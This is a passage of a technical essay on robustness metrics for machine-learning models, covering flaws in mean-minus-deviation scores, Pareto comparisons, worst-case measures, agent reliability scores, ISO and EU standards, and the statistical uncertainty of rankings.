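The calculation needs only a set of conditions, such as different kinds of weather or different wordings of an instruction, and does not require a clean result. *DARC* (2026), a recent example, presents a method for choosing among a language model's possible responses. It combines the average reward for a response with a measure of how much the reward varies when the wording changes slightly, and gives that measure a fixed weight of 1.99.

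This kind of score can also penalise an improvement. Suppose one robot succeeds in 50%, 60% and 70% of attempts under three conditions, and another succeeds in 50%, 60% and 100%. The second does at least as well under every condition and has a higher mean, 70% against 60%, but its standard deviation is also higher, 21.6 points against 8.2. With k = 1, the second therefore scores lower, 48.4 against 51.8.

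A short calculation shows when this happens. If one of n results, x, rises slightly, the score changes at the rate:

(1/n) × (1 − k × (x − mean) / standard deviation)

Improving a result x lowers the score if x is already more than 1/k standard deviations above the mean. With k = 2, this applies to any result more than half a standard deviation above the mean.

Financial mathematicians have known about this for a long time. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) gives an example with three equally likely outcomes. An investment that yields −0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 has a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation than one that yields −0.3, 0.6 or 2.4. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) notes that combining a mean with any positive multiple of the standard deviation breaks the rule that better outcomes should never count as worse. (For a fixed number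 of equally weighted conditions, a small enough k is safe. With three conditions, the limit is about 0.71.)

There are two straightforward repairs. The first, from the portfolio paper, is to ignore any part of the good results that would lower the score. With k = 1, this caps the third result at 63.7% for both robots, so they tie at 52.1. The second is to penalise only bad results, by subtracting k times the average shortfall below the mean. The shortfall is 3.3 points for the first robot and 10 for the second, so with k = 1 they score 56.7 and 60, and the better robot scores higher. With this penalty, no improvement can lower the score as long as k is at most 1.

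### Keeping two axes

Designers can also report the mean and standard deviation separately. In *CreditAudit*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on three sets of multiple-choice questions while varying the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. For example, they told the models to give only the letter of the answer in one version and to be cautious and check their work in another. They plotted each model's average accuracy against its standard deviation across the prompts.

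A model is on the Pareto front of such a plot if no other model is at least as good on both axes and better on one. Only three of the 13 models qualify:

| Model | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 81.87% | 1.24 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 80.13% | 0.72 points |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 70.77% | 0.63 points |

Seed-1.6 beats every model except Gemini-2.5-Pro on both quality and stability, so a buyer can rule out the other ten without deciding how much weight to give stability. Choosing between Seed-1.6 and Gemini-2.5-Pro does require that decision. If the buyer scored models by mean minus k standard deviations, Gemini-2.5-Pro would move ahead only for k above about 3.3.

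For agents and other high-stakes uses, Song and colleagues recommend picking a group of stable models first and then the most accurate model within that group, because an agent calls a model many times and an occasional badly formatted answer or wrong choice of tool can ruin a long task. The rule selects Seed-1.6, which also has the highest average. Between Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.5, however, it would select Qwen3-32B, which is in the most stable group but averages 59.1%, compared with 66.8% for GLM-4.5. Giving up 7.7 points of accuracy to reduce the standard deviation from 1.51 to 1.30 points is a poor trade for almost anyone.

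The standard deviation on the plot can also hide instability, because Song and colleagues average the scores from the three question sets before calculating it. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite has an overall standard deviation of 2.63 points, the highest in the group, but its standard deviation on MMLU-Pro, one of the three sets, is 11.07.

Plotting quality and stability on separate axes doesn't automatically solve the problem of penalised improvements. On a plot of mean against standard deviation, both robots above would be on the Pareto front, even though the second is never worse than the first. On a plot of clean accuracy against retention, the model with 0.70 on both tests would also stay on the front alongside one with 0.80 clean and 0.70 shifted accuracy. Plotting clean accuracy against shifted accuracy would remove the inferior model from the front.

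This is a good reason to follow Chen and colleagues, who recommend reporting clean and perturbed success together, with retention as a supplement and its denominator shown. Readers need the clean result even when they have the absolute error under shift because, as Windmann and colleagues point out, a low error during a sensor fault may just reflect a low error on clean data. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues prefer to measure robustness by whether the model's answers match, so that the same scores don't represent both performance and robustness.

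### When people need one number

Separate scores for quality and stability often don't settle which model is better, but a company that will deploy only one has to choose. A single score is also easier to explain to a manager or a customer, and software that automatically tries thousands of model settings needs a single target to optimise.

A buyer who can estimate q, the share of inputs that will be shifted, can rank models by expected accuracy, as in the comparison of A and B at the start:

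expected accuracy = (1 − q) × C + q × S = C × (1 − q × drop rate)

The second version combines quality and stability, but it is still a weighted average of clean and shifted accuracy, so it never penalises a model for improving one without worsening the other. It also replaces a vague preference between quality and stability with a factual question about how often inputs are shifted. If one model has 90% clean and 60% shifted accuracy and another has 85% and 70%, the first has the higher expected accuracy when fewer than a third of inputs are shifted, and the second when more are.

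Mistakes under shift may also do more harm. If 10% of inputs are shifted and an error on one of them does ten times as much harm as an error on an unshifted input, shifted accuracy should get 53% of the weight. A designer who wants to emphasise robustness can weight shifted accuracy by harm in this way, without using retention.

The choice of formula is most important when people optimise for the score. In 2024 the consumer lender Home Credit ran a public contest to predict which borrowers would default, and wanted models that stayed accurate over time. Medina and Kong, in *Home Credit*, describe the metric:

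score = average weekly Gini + 88 × min(0, slope) − 0.5 × standard deviation of the residuals

The Gini measures how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers in a given week, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The slope comes from a straight line fitted to the weekly Gini values, and the residuals are the distances of those values from the line. A model that gets worse over time has a negative slope and receives a large penalty.

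Suppose a model's Gini falls steadily from 0.65 to 0.60 over 51 weeks. The average is 0.625 and the slope is −0.001, so the score is 0.625 − 0.088, or 0.537. A contestant can raise the score to 0.600 by deliberately spoiling the early predictions so that the Gini is 0.60 in every week, even though this makes the model worse in 50 of the 51 weeks.

Contestants soon noticed this. An entrant's account, Weights & Biases' *Creating a predictive models to assess the risk of mortgage clients*, describes how they adjusted their models' outputs on the test data to cancel the penalty, and how the organisers began looking for a new metric. Coggle数据科学 (2024), in *Kaggle Home Credit 暂停评测 & 评分讨论*, listed replacements that included the mean minus 0.90 standard deviations. That would give the honest model 0.612 and the spoiled one 0.600, but it would still reward a subtler trick, since the nine best weeks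 are far enough above the mean for a contestant to gain by making the predictions for those weeks slightly worse. The contest's stability metric is still used, for example in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) to test a method for building credit models.

### Tests for a composite score

Designers can catch most of these faults before they publish a score:

1. Improve each raw result in turn and leave the others unchanged. The score should never get worse.
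2. Calculate the score for a perfect model, one that fails completely, one that guesses and one that always gives the same answer. The order should make sense.
3. List the pairs of models that the score ranks differently from shifted accuracy, and explain why the new order is better.
4. Remove the weakest model and check that the others stay in the same order.
5. Ask someone else to recalculate the totals from the published components.

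The first test is easy to automate. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), a composite score for how economically organisations use AI models, applied the test to three metrics for 39 organisations. Raising and lowering each metric by three different amounts gave 684 usable cases. The score moved in the expected direction in 665 of them and didn't change in the other 19.

To test a robustness score, the experimenter has to vary clean and shifted accuracy directly, because varying the score's components can miss the fault. The average of clean accuracy and retention rises whenever one component rises and the other stays the same. But raising clean accuracy at constant retention also raises shifted accuracy. The fault appears only when the experimenter raises clean accuracy and holds shifted accuracy fixed.

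## Worst cases and minimum requirements

A composite score can pass all five of those tests and still hide a complete failure, because good results elsewhere can make up for it. In the robot experiments by Chen and colleagues, for example, OpenVLA-OFT kept 52.6% of its clean success rate across all 22 perturbations, and AVA-VLA kept 52.3%. But when the instruction included irrelevant clauses, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 2 of 600 attempts and AVA-VLA in 8. A single extra clause was enough to cause this, while the other five models kept about 60–73% of their success.

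The failure barely affects overall retention because distracting clauses are only one of 22 perturbations. If OpenVLA-OFT did as well with distracting clauses as it does with other changes to its instructions, its overall retention would rise only from 52.6% to 55.5%.

Averaging over severity levels can hide a collapse too. The model π0.5 has the best overall retention of the seven, at 64.6%. Under motion blur, its retention falls from 67.0% at the mildest level to 35.6% and then to 0.5%, which is one success in 200 attempts. With the camera badly out of focus, it failed all 200 attempts.

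### Why better weights don't solve the problem

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves that in every weighted average, good results can hide a serious failure, a weakness it calls compensatory masking. The paper studies software that reads invoices and bank statements, where thousands of correctly read words can outweigh one wrong amount.

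Suppose a score is a weighted average of two or more qualities, each between 0 and 1, with positive weights that add up to 1. Choose any one of the qualities as critical and call its weight w. There are then always two possible systems, A and B, such that A has the better score but B is better on the critical quality. The proof constructs them:

1. Let A be perfect on everything except the critical quality, where it gets 0. Its score is 1 − w.
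2. Let B get the same value b on every quality, with b above 0 but below 1 − w. Its score is b.
3. A's score is higher, although it fails completely on the critical quality and B does not.

If all 22 qualities have equal weight, A scores 95.5% and beats a system that scores 95% on everything, even though A scores zero on the critical quality. If the critical quality gets half of the total weight, A scores only 50%, but it still beats a system that scores 49% on everything. A larger weight makes the average less likely to hide a critical failure, but it can still do so. A geometric mean would give A a score of zero, but it can still hide less extreme failures. For example, a system that scores 0.50 on one of 22 qualities and 1.00 on the rest has a geometric mean of 0.97.

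The proposition shows that such pairs can exist, not that they are common, but the robot results do contain one. AVA-VLA succeeds in 49.7% of all perturbed attempts and UniVLA in 39.7%, but when the instructions are distracting, AVA-VLA succeeds in 1.3% and UniVLA in 51.7%. For a robot that will often receive such instructions, UniVLA is the better choice despite its lower average.

Lonkar recommends using composite scores only to rank systems that already meet every critical requirement.

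### Scoring by the worst results

The simplest score that allows no compensation is the minimum over shifts:

worst-shift score = min(S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ)

Here S₁ to Sₙ are the model's results under each of the n shifts. Worst-group accuracy applies the same idea to groups of inputs or people. The evaluator calculates the share of correct answers in each group and reports the lowest. Koh and colleagues used this measure for their toxic-comment model.

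A less extreme option is the mean of the worst fraction. The evaluator sorts the n results from worst to best and averages the first m. This gives the minimum when m is 1 and the ordinary average when m equals n.

The table shows these measures for three of the robot models, with retention calculated from the published success rates. The "worst domain" is the lowest of the averages for the five parts of the system that Chen and colleagues disturbed: vision, language, the robot's sense of its own position, its actions and its environment.

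| Model | All 22 perturbations | Worst domain | Worst five perturbations | Worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 64.6% | 58.0% | 42.7% | 34.2% |
| TBD-VLA | 62.3% | 52.1% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 60.4% | 56.3% | 43.4% | 38.4% |

The ranking of the seven models depends on how the evaluator groups the results. π0.5 has the best average, but GR00T-N1.7 is best when each model is judged by its worst perturbation. If the groups are the five domains, CogACT leads with 58.7%. All three rankings use the same test results. Someone who defines the groups after seeing the results could choose the winner, so the groups need a justification that does not depend on the results.

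Minimums are also noisy. Suppose a model's true success rate is 70% under each of 22 perturbations, and an experimenter makes 600 independent attempts at each. The lowest of the 22 measured rates will be about 66% on average, by chance alone. If the experimenter splits the same attempts into 66 conditions of 200 attempts each, the expected minimum is about 62%. Dividing the data more finely can therefore make a model look worse even though the model hasn't changed.

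A minimum also ignores everything except the worst result. Suppose one model scores 70% under 21 shifts and 40% under a 22nd, while another scores 41% under all 22. The first model has the lower minimum, although its average is 68.6%. A developer who trains for the minimum has no reason to fix the second-worst problem until the worst one improves.

If one condition is nearly impossible, the minimum may not distinguish between models. π0.5, TBD-VLA, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA each succeeded in at most one of 200 attempts in their worst combination of perturbation and severity. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in at least 16.5% of attempts in every condition, which is an advantage if the robot will ever meet those conditions. But an experimenter could reduce any model's minimum to zero by covering the camera completely.

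Averaging the worst five results reduces these problems, since it uses more data and more kinds of improvement raise the score. In the table, it also shrinks the gap between π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 from 4.2 points to 0.7. But it brings back some masking, because four moderately bad results can partly compensate for a terrible one.

### Searching for the worst case in existing data

All these measures require someone to define the groups first. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) presents a method that searches an existing dataset for the subpopulation on which a model does worst. The evaluator only has to specify what may change, what must stay the same and how large the subpopulation should be.

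Their example is a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from patients' records. Hospitals differ in how readily doctors order a particular blood test. To examine that difference alone, the evaluator lets the rate of test orders change but keeps the mix of ages and diseases fixed. Without this restriction, the search could return patients with an unusual mix of ages, and the evaluator would learn little about the effect of testing habits.

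Let Z be the variables that must keep their distribution, W the variables that may shift, and f the size of the subpopulation as a fraction of the data. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate μ(W, Z), the expected loss for each combination of W and Z. The loss can be 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one.
2. For each value of Z, find the cut-off η(Z) above which the worst fraction f of these expected losses lie.
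3. Select that worst fraction within each value of Z, so that the distribution of Z stays the same.
4. Calculate the average loss of the selected cases.

If the estimates are exact, the result equals:

worst-case loss = average of [η(Z) + max(μ(W, Z) − η(Z), 0) / f]

Suppose doctors test 20% of a group of patients who are alike in every fixed respect. The model misdiagnoses 10% of the tested patients and 4% of the others, so its overall error is 5.2%. With f = 0.5, the worst half contains all the tested patients, who are 20% of the population, and enough untested patients to make up the other 30%. The cut-off is 4%, and the formula gives 4 + (0.2 × 6)/0.5, or 6.4%. Tested patients make up 40% of this half, so 6.4% is the error to expect at a hospital that orders twice as many tests for otherwise identical patients.

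The method selects the worst 5% of cases by expected loss. If it selected actual mistakes instead, any model with an error rate of at least 5% would have a worst-case error of 100%, so the measure could not distinguish between these models.

Subbaswamy and colleagues checked their estimates against a second hospital. They evaluated the model on 10,000 emergency patients from Hospital A, where doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients. Hospital B had similar patients but a rate of 23%. In Hospital A's data, the worst-case subpopulation reached 23% when f was 0.39. The model's estimated accuracy on that subpopulation was roughly equal to its actual accuracy at Hospital B, which was well within the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

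This is encouraging, but it is only one hospital, and choosing which value of f to look at required knowing that hospital's ordering rate. In the worst subpopulations the search found, test orders were less strongly correlated with sepsis, so the model would probably do worse at hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively. Even so, doubling the ordering rate lowered accuracy only slightly.

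The same curves can be used to compare models. A second sepsis model, trained to be stable when testing habits change, was significantly more accurate than the ordinary one on the worst 10% of patients and on smaller fractions. The ordinary model was still more accurate on every worst-case subpopulation than qSOFA, a simple warning score that hospitals already use. That comparison may be more useful to a regulator than the worst-case accuracy alone, because rejecting the model would leave doctors with qSOFA.

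Reweighting cannot show what will happen in situations that are absent from the data. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that some events in an intensive care unit never occur in an emergency department. Small values of f also require a lot of data, because the variance of the estimate scales with 1/f². The statistical models that estimate expected loss may smooth over a small group with very high losses, which makes the worst case look better than it is.

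### Reliability scores for AI agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, average some dimensions and keep another out of the average. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. One set of tasks consisted of 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires research and several steps of reasoning. The other was a set of 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. (The original set has 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.)

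Each agent attempted every task five times under ordinary conditions. The experimenters also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%. They then calculated three scores between 0 and 1:

- Robustness is the average of three retention ratios, for tool failures, changed formats and reworded instructions. Any ratio above 1 counts as 1.
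- Consistency is the average of three measures of how similar repeated attempts are in their outcomes, their actions and their use of resources.
- Predictability is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of the three. It excludes accuracy, so a weak agent can score well. If p is the share of successful attempts at a task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts gets 0.36, while one that always fails gets 1.

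Capping retention at 1 stops an apparent improvement under one perturbation from offsetting a loss under another. It also means random variation can only lower the score of an agent whose performance doesn't change. For example, measured ratios of 1.05 and 0.95 average 1.00 without the cap and 0.975 with it.

Rabanser and colleagues measure safety separately:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

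A violation is a breach of rules such as checking a customer's identity or charging the right amount. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. The researchers leave safety out of the average because it is a tail risk, meaning that rare events cause most of the harm. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions and causes serious harm in 1% of tasks. Its safety score would be 0.99, and its average across all four dimensions would be 0.8475. A perfectly safe agent would average 0.85, only 0.0025 more.

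They therefore impose a hard constraint against any deterioration in safety. This is sensible for comparing a new agent with the one it replaces, but it sets no minimum for the first agent's safety. The safety score is also an average, so an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks gets the same 0.99 as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. A separate limit on high-severity violations would be better at preventing disasters.

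Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with a moderate rise on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration (the match between confidence and actual success) and compliance with safety rules improved clearly in recent models, but outcome consistency stayed low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

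Most agents scored close to the maximum for tool failures and changed formats, so these two tests barely distinguished between them. These parts of the score also had little room to improve, which may explain some of the flat overall trend. Reworded instructions separated the models much better, but the retention ratio for rewording is only one ninth of the overall score. An agent whose ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.60 would therefore lose just 0.033 overall.

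The researchers acknowledge that they tested only some of the perturbations that agents meet in practice, and that two benchmarks cover few of the tasks agents do. They used only one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark, and others might produce different results. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. Where they could, the researchers ran the models at their least random setting, which may make agents look more reliable than they are in ordinary use. They call their choice of metrics and averages subjective.

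### Grade bands and pass marks

Some designers attach verbal labels to scores. Silva and colleagues divide the 0–100 score of their tool AURORA into five bands: "not robust" (up to 20), "weakly robust", "moderately robust", "robust" (from 61) and "very robust" (from 81). The only reason they give for these limits is to make the score interpretable.

Equal bands are easy to remember, but the scores don't justify their labels. A model gets 61 if attackers push 39% of records into the class they want, 39% of predictions change and accuracy falls by 39%. Few operators of a network-intrusion detector would call that robust. The detector that Silva and colleagues tested is "robust" when they average over the realistic attack methods (a score of 65) and "not robust" when they use the most effective ones (13). It is "very robust" (83) when they average over the unrealistic attacks, which were designed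 for images, and a user who saw only the label couldn't tell that those attacks were unsuitable.

Pass marks are more useful if they come from the consequences of failure. In Lonkar's scheme, a system qualifies for automatic use only if it meets two conditions:

- Its composite score is at least τ.
- For every critical requirement g, U_g is no higher than η_g.

Here η_g is the highest acceptable error rate, which the people responsible for the workflow must fix before they see the test results. U_g is an upper confidence bound on the system's true error rate. Lonkar uses the bound instead of the measured rate because a small test can easily miss rare errors. If a system makes no errors in n independent cases, the bound is:

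U = 1 − α^(1/n)

At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), 200 attempts without an error give an upper bound of 1.5% on the error rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 2,995 cases without an error. The cases must also be independent, and invoices from the same supplier are not independent.

The number of cases needed rises further when a system must meet several requirements. Someone who wants 95% confidence in 22 requirements at once can divide the remaining 5% among them. Each requirement then needs about 6,084 error-free cases, or nearly 134,000 in total. Strict minimum requirements therefore take many cases to verify, and a designer who makes every result critical may find that no practical test can establish a pass.

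Lonkar also shows how to calculate a cut-off from costs. Suppose software reads an amount correctly with probability q, an error costs L, a human check costs c, and a share r of the checked amounts are still wrong. Checking has the lower expected cost when:

q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose a check costs €5 and leaves 1% of amounts wrong. If an error would cost €1,000, a person should check the reading whenever q, the software's confidence in it, is below 98.5%. If an error would cost €50, the cut-off is 89%. The same software therefore needs different cut-offs for different fields. These calculations assume that someone can estimate the costs and that the software's confidence is accurate, but other people can examine those assumptions.

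Rabanser and colleagues likewise recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without supervision. An agent that succeeds in 90% of tasks may be useful if a person reviews its work but unacceptable if its output takes effect immediately. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before deploying an agent, but they don't propose any numbers.

### What official standards require

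ISO/IEC 24029 is the international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report, gives background on statistical, formal and empirical methods, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) is its European edition. Part 2, which ISO/IEC (2023) published as a full standard, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which prove that a network has a given robustness property. Part 3, which covers statistical methods, is still a draft, and ISO has closed the voting on it.

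The draft text of Part 3, which ISO dated December 2025, has the most to say about minimum requirements. Besides setting a threshold in advance, the assessor must justify it in writing, based on the task, the intended use and good practice. Each part of the system's domain has to meet its own threshold, so a good average over the whole domain is not enough. Where possible, the assessor must test each perturbation separately and also test meaningful combinations of them. (Chen and colleagues' robot benchmark applies only one perturbation at a time.)

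Applying a threshold to each perturbation separately can change whether a model passes. Suppose an assessor allowed the robot models to lose at most 40 percentage points of success. π0.5 would pass over all perturbations, where it loses 34.3 points, but fail under motion blur, where it loses 63.7. Each of the seven models would fail under at least one perturbation.

The draft contains no numerical thresholds. If the developers set none at the beginning of a project, they must define one during development, using a baseline measurement of performance. This is practical when nobody knows what is achievable, but it could let a developer choose a limit that the system already meets. One of the draft's methods estimates how small a change could alter a decision, and another estimates how simple the network's output is. The draft recommends using both to compare networks and advises against treating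 the results as absolute measures of robustness.

European standards for Article 15 of the AI Act are at an earlier stage. They matter because a system that follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to conform to the Act, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The Commission requested standards that are based on risk assessment and reflect the state of the art.

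The plan for the robustness standard has changed. In May 2025, DIN listed accuracy and robustness together as Part 2 of the *AI trustworthiness framework*, but it now lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. Guidance from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, names the combined Part 2 as the future basis for assessing both. CEN's draft *Artificial Intelligence*, which covers evaluation methods and metrics for computer vision, went out for comment in March 2026.

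In the meantime, companies have to work from more general advice. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* offers a yes-or-no checklist, and one item is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider could answer yes even if the system had failed those tests.

Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Commission recognises in its request the need for a range of technical options suited to a system's purpose, but that the planned standards are too general to provide them. They propose several layers of standards, because the right tests and metrics depend on the use, the data and the model.

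## How far the ranking can be trusted

Chen and colleagues report retention to two decimal places but give no margins of error: 62.30% for TBD-VLA, 62.06% for CogACT and 60.40% for GR00T-N1.7. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds would change all three figures and might change their order.

### The standard error of retention

A standard error is the typical distance between a measured value and the value that an unlimited number of attempts would give. Retention has errors from both shifted performance S and clean performance C. If the errors are small and independent, they combine like this:

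(SE of retention / retention)² ≈ (SE of S / S)² + (SE of C / C)²

This works because the logarithm of retention is log S − log C. A small change in a logarithm is a relative change, and the variances of independent errors add up. For a success rate p measured on n independent attempts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For GR00T-N1.7, the calculation is:

- Clean success is 95% on 200 attempts. The standard error is 1.54 points, or 1.62% of the value.
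- Perturbed success is 57.38% on 13,200 attempts. The standard error is 0.43 points, or 0.75% of the value.
- The combined relative error is √(1.62² + 0.75²), or 1.79%. Since retention is 60.4%, its standard error is about 1.1 points.

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 58.3% to 62.5%. The standard errors for TBD-VLA and CogACT are 1.1 and 1.2 points. The gap between those two models is 0.24 points with a standard error of 1.6, so the experiment can't show which of them keeps more of its performance. It also can't distinguish either one from GR00T-N1.7. The leader, π0.5, is about three standard errors above GR00T-N1.7 but only 1.7 standard errors above TBD-VLA, so its first place is uncertain.

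The clean attempts are 1.5% of the total but account for 82% of the variance in GR00T-N1.7's retention. Running 800 more clean attempts would cut the standard error to 0.6 points, while running 13,200 more perturbed ones would barely change it. Chen and colleagues use the same 200 clean attempts as the reference for all 66 combinations of perturbation and severity, so a clean score that is too high by chance lowers every retention figure for that model.

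### Shared tasks and seeds

The 13,200 perturbed attempts are not independent, because they are 66 perturbed versions of each of the same 200 combinations of task and seed. A robot that can't grasp the wine bottle will probably fail with it under most perturbations, and 66 such failures contain less information than 66 failures on unrelated tasks. If outcomes from the same starting point have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of S is 1 + 65 × 0.1, or 7.5, times as large, and the 13,200 attempts contain only as much information as 1,760 independent ones. This correlation alone would raise the standard error of GR00T-N1.7's retention to 1.6 points.

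However, the clean attempts use the same tasks and seeds. An easy set of starting points raises both C and S, so some of the luck cancels out in the ratio. The formula for this case subtracts 2r × (SE of S / S) × (SE of C / C), where r is the correlation between the two errors. If r is 0.5, the standard error returns to about 1.1 points. We can't calculate either correlation from the published averages, so a proper calculation requires the individual outcomes.

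With those outcomes, an analyst can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. To compare two models on the 40 tasks:

1. Draw 40 tasks at random, allowing repeats.
2. For each drawn task, take all the clean and perturbed attempts by both models.
3. Calculate the two retentions and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

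This bootstrap is paired because it keeps the two models' results on each task together, and clustered because it resamples whole tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing whenever practical if models answer the same questions, and clustering if questions come in related groups. Pairing usually narrows the interval because a hard task tends to lower both models' scores, while clustering usually widens it.

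Whether to resample tasks or pairs of attempts depends on whether the claim covers new tasks or only those tested. *ChunkTrust* (2026), a method for deciding how many planned steps a robot should carry out before replanning, raised success from 56.7% to 63.5% over 2,000 simulated attempts per method. Resampling the 50 tasks gives an interval of 3.75 to 9.95 points for the gain, which is the better guide to new tasks. Resampling pairs within each task and setting, using the 1,240 pairs with exactly matched seeds and instructions, gives a narrower interval of 5.08 to 10.08 points that applies only to the tested tasks.

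Repeated attempts from the same start shouldn't be counted as separate starts. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) tests each robot policy three times on 2,000 scenes, averages the results for each scene and then resamples the scenes. When a robot does several jobs in a row and each depends on the state the last one left, the whole run should be resampled as one unit. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) adds that estimates from this kind of resampling can be unreliable when there are few runs.

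An analyst can also resample the shifts. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how language models react to altered prompts, resamples its six benchmarks to see how much the average drop depends on which ones it includes. The choice of shifts also matters for the robots. π0.5 keeps more of its success than TBD-VLA under 17 of the 22 perturbations, but it is more than 30 points behind under motion blur and defocus, so its average lead is only 2.3 points. The standard error of that lead is 1.4 points when only the attempts count as random, but 3.3 points if the 22 perturbations are treated as a sample from the many that a robot could meet. More attempts at the same 22 perturbations would not reduce the added uncertainty.

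The top score needs extra caution because it probably reflects luck as well as quality. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that luck adds 1.12 points to the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI agents fix software bugs. The benchmark's leading group has 13 models when the paper's method retains 80% of the resampled ranks and 29 when it retains 99%.

### A lucky clean result makes a model look fragile

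Many reports use clean performance to measure quality and retention, which is perturbed success divided by clean success, to measure stability. A higher clean result therefore raises the first score and lowers the second. Suppose two laboratories test identical copies of GR00T-N1.7 and both measure 57.38% perturbed success. The first laboratory records 193 successes in 200 clean attempts and the second records 187, each about one standard deviation from the expected 190. Retention is then 59.5% in the first laboratory and 61.4% in the second, so the copy that scores higher on clean tasks looks more fragile.

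If many laboratories did this, the correlation between clean success and retention would be about −1.62/1.79, or −0.91, even though every copy was the same. Real differences between models weaken this correlation. If the models' true clean success and true retention are unrelated, and each varies between models by as much as its measurement error, the expected correlation is −0.45. If the true differences are three times as large as the errors, it is −0.09.

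Among Chen and colleagues' seven models, clean success and retention have a correlation of +0.67, so real differences outweigh the noise there. Random error is more likely to mislead when the leading models are within a point or two of each other on clean data, because it could then create the appearance of a trade-off between quality and stability. Switching to the absolute drop doesn't help, since a lucky clean result also increases the drop.

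Using separate clean samples for clean success and retention would keep the two scores from sharing a source of error. An experimenter could split the 200 clean attempts in half and use 100 for each score, but this would raise the standard error of GR00T-N1.7's retention from 1.1 to 1.5 points. It is better to run another 200 clean attempts with new seeds.

This kind of noise can't explain why Navarro and colleagues' quality and stability rankings are almost opposite. Both scores divide by the model's errors on the shifted benchmarks, so when chance raises those errors, both scores fall, which would make the correlation between them more positive.

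### Differences between training runs

The standard errors so far apply to one trained copy of each model. Retraining the same design with a different random seed produces a slightly different model, and the difference can be larger under distribution shift.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 copies of the image classifier ResNet-18 on ImageNet and changed only the seed. Some of the variation in their scores came from the limited number of test images, because each copy happened to get different borderline images right. Jordan estimated the remaining variation, which reflects real differences between copies, as:

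variance of true accuracy = n/(n − 1) × (variance of measured accuracy − variance expected if errors on different images were independent)

Across copies of the model, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 0.071 on ImageNetV2 and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings. On the drawings, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by more than a point. Copies that are almost equally accurate on clean data can therefore differ noticeably in robustness, and Jordan couldn't explain why.

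More recent evidence is similar, though from fewer runs. *Sherpa* (2026), which trains language models to teach, reports standard deviations over three training runs of 1.6 points on familiar material and 2.6 on unfamiliar material. Certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof rules out a successful small attack, can vary far more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds, but certified robustness is a different property from accuracy under distribution shift.

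A close ranking can stay the same when the models are retrained. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) trained two robot models with five seeds each and tested them on LIBERO-Plus, a robustness benchmark. EffVLA averaged 79.0% and OFT 77.9%, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.5 points. EffVLA scored higher with every seed, because both models tended to do well or badly with the same seeds. But EffVLA's worst run scored 77.2% and OFT's best runs scored 79.0%, so comparing single runs with different seeds could have reversed the order.

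The same trained model can score differently when retested. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) repeatedly tested the same copies of GR00T-N1.5 on the same scenes. Success rates varied by around 2–3% because the model uses random noise to generate its movements.

Navarro and colleagues attribute all their reported differences to the shift, but they can't establish that from single training runs. Suppose a design's errors vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3%. Its average stability over the three benchmarks would then have a standard deviation of about 3.5%. Averaging doesn't reduce the variation much because the same UNIFORM run is the reference for all three. The difference between two designs would have a standard deviation of about 5%, more than the gap between MTR at 0.99 and Wayformer at 0.95.

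This matters to a researcher who claims that one design or training method is more robust than another, but not much to a company that wants to buy one of the exact models tested.

### Changing the weights and the protocol

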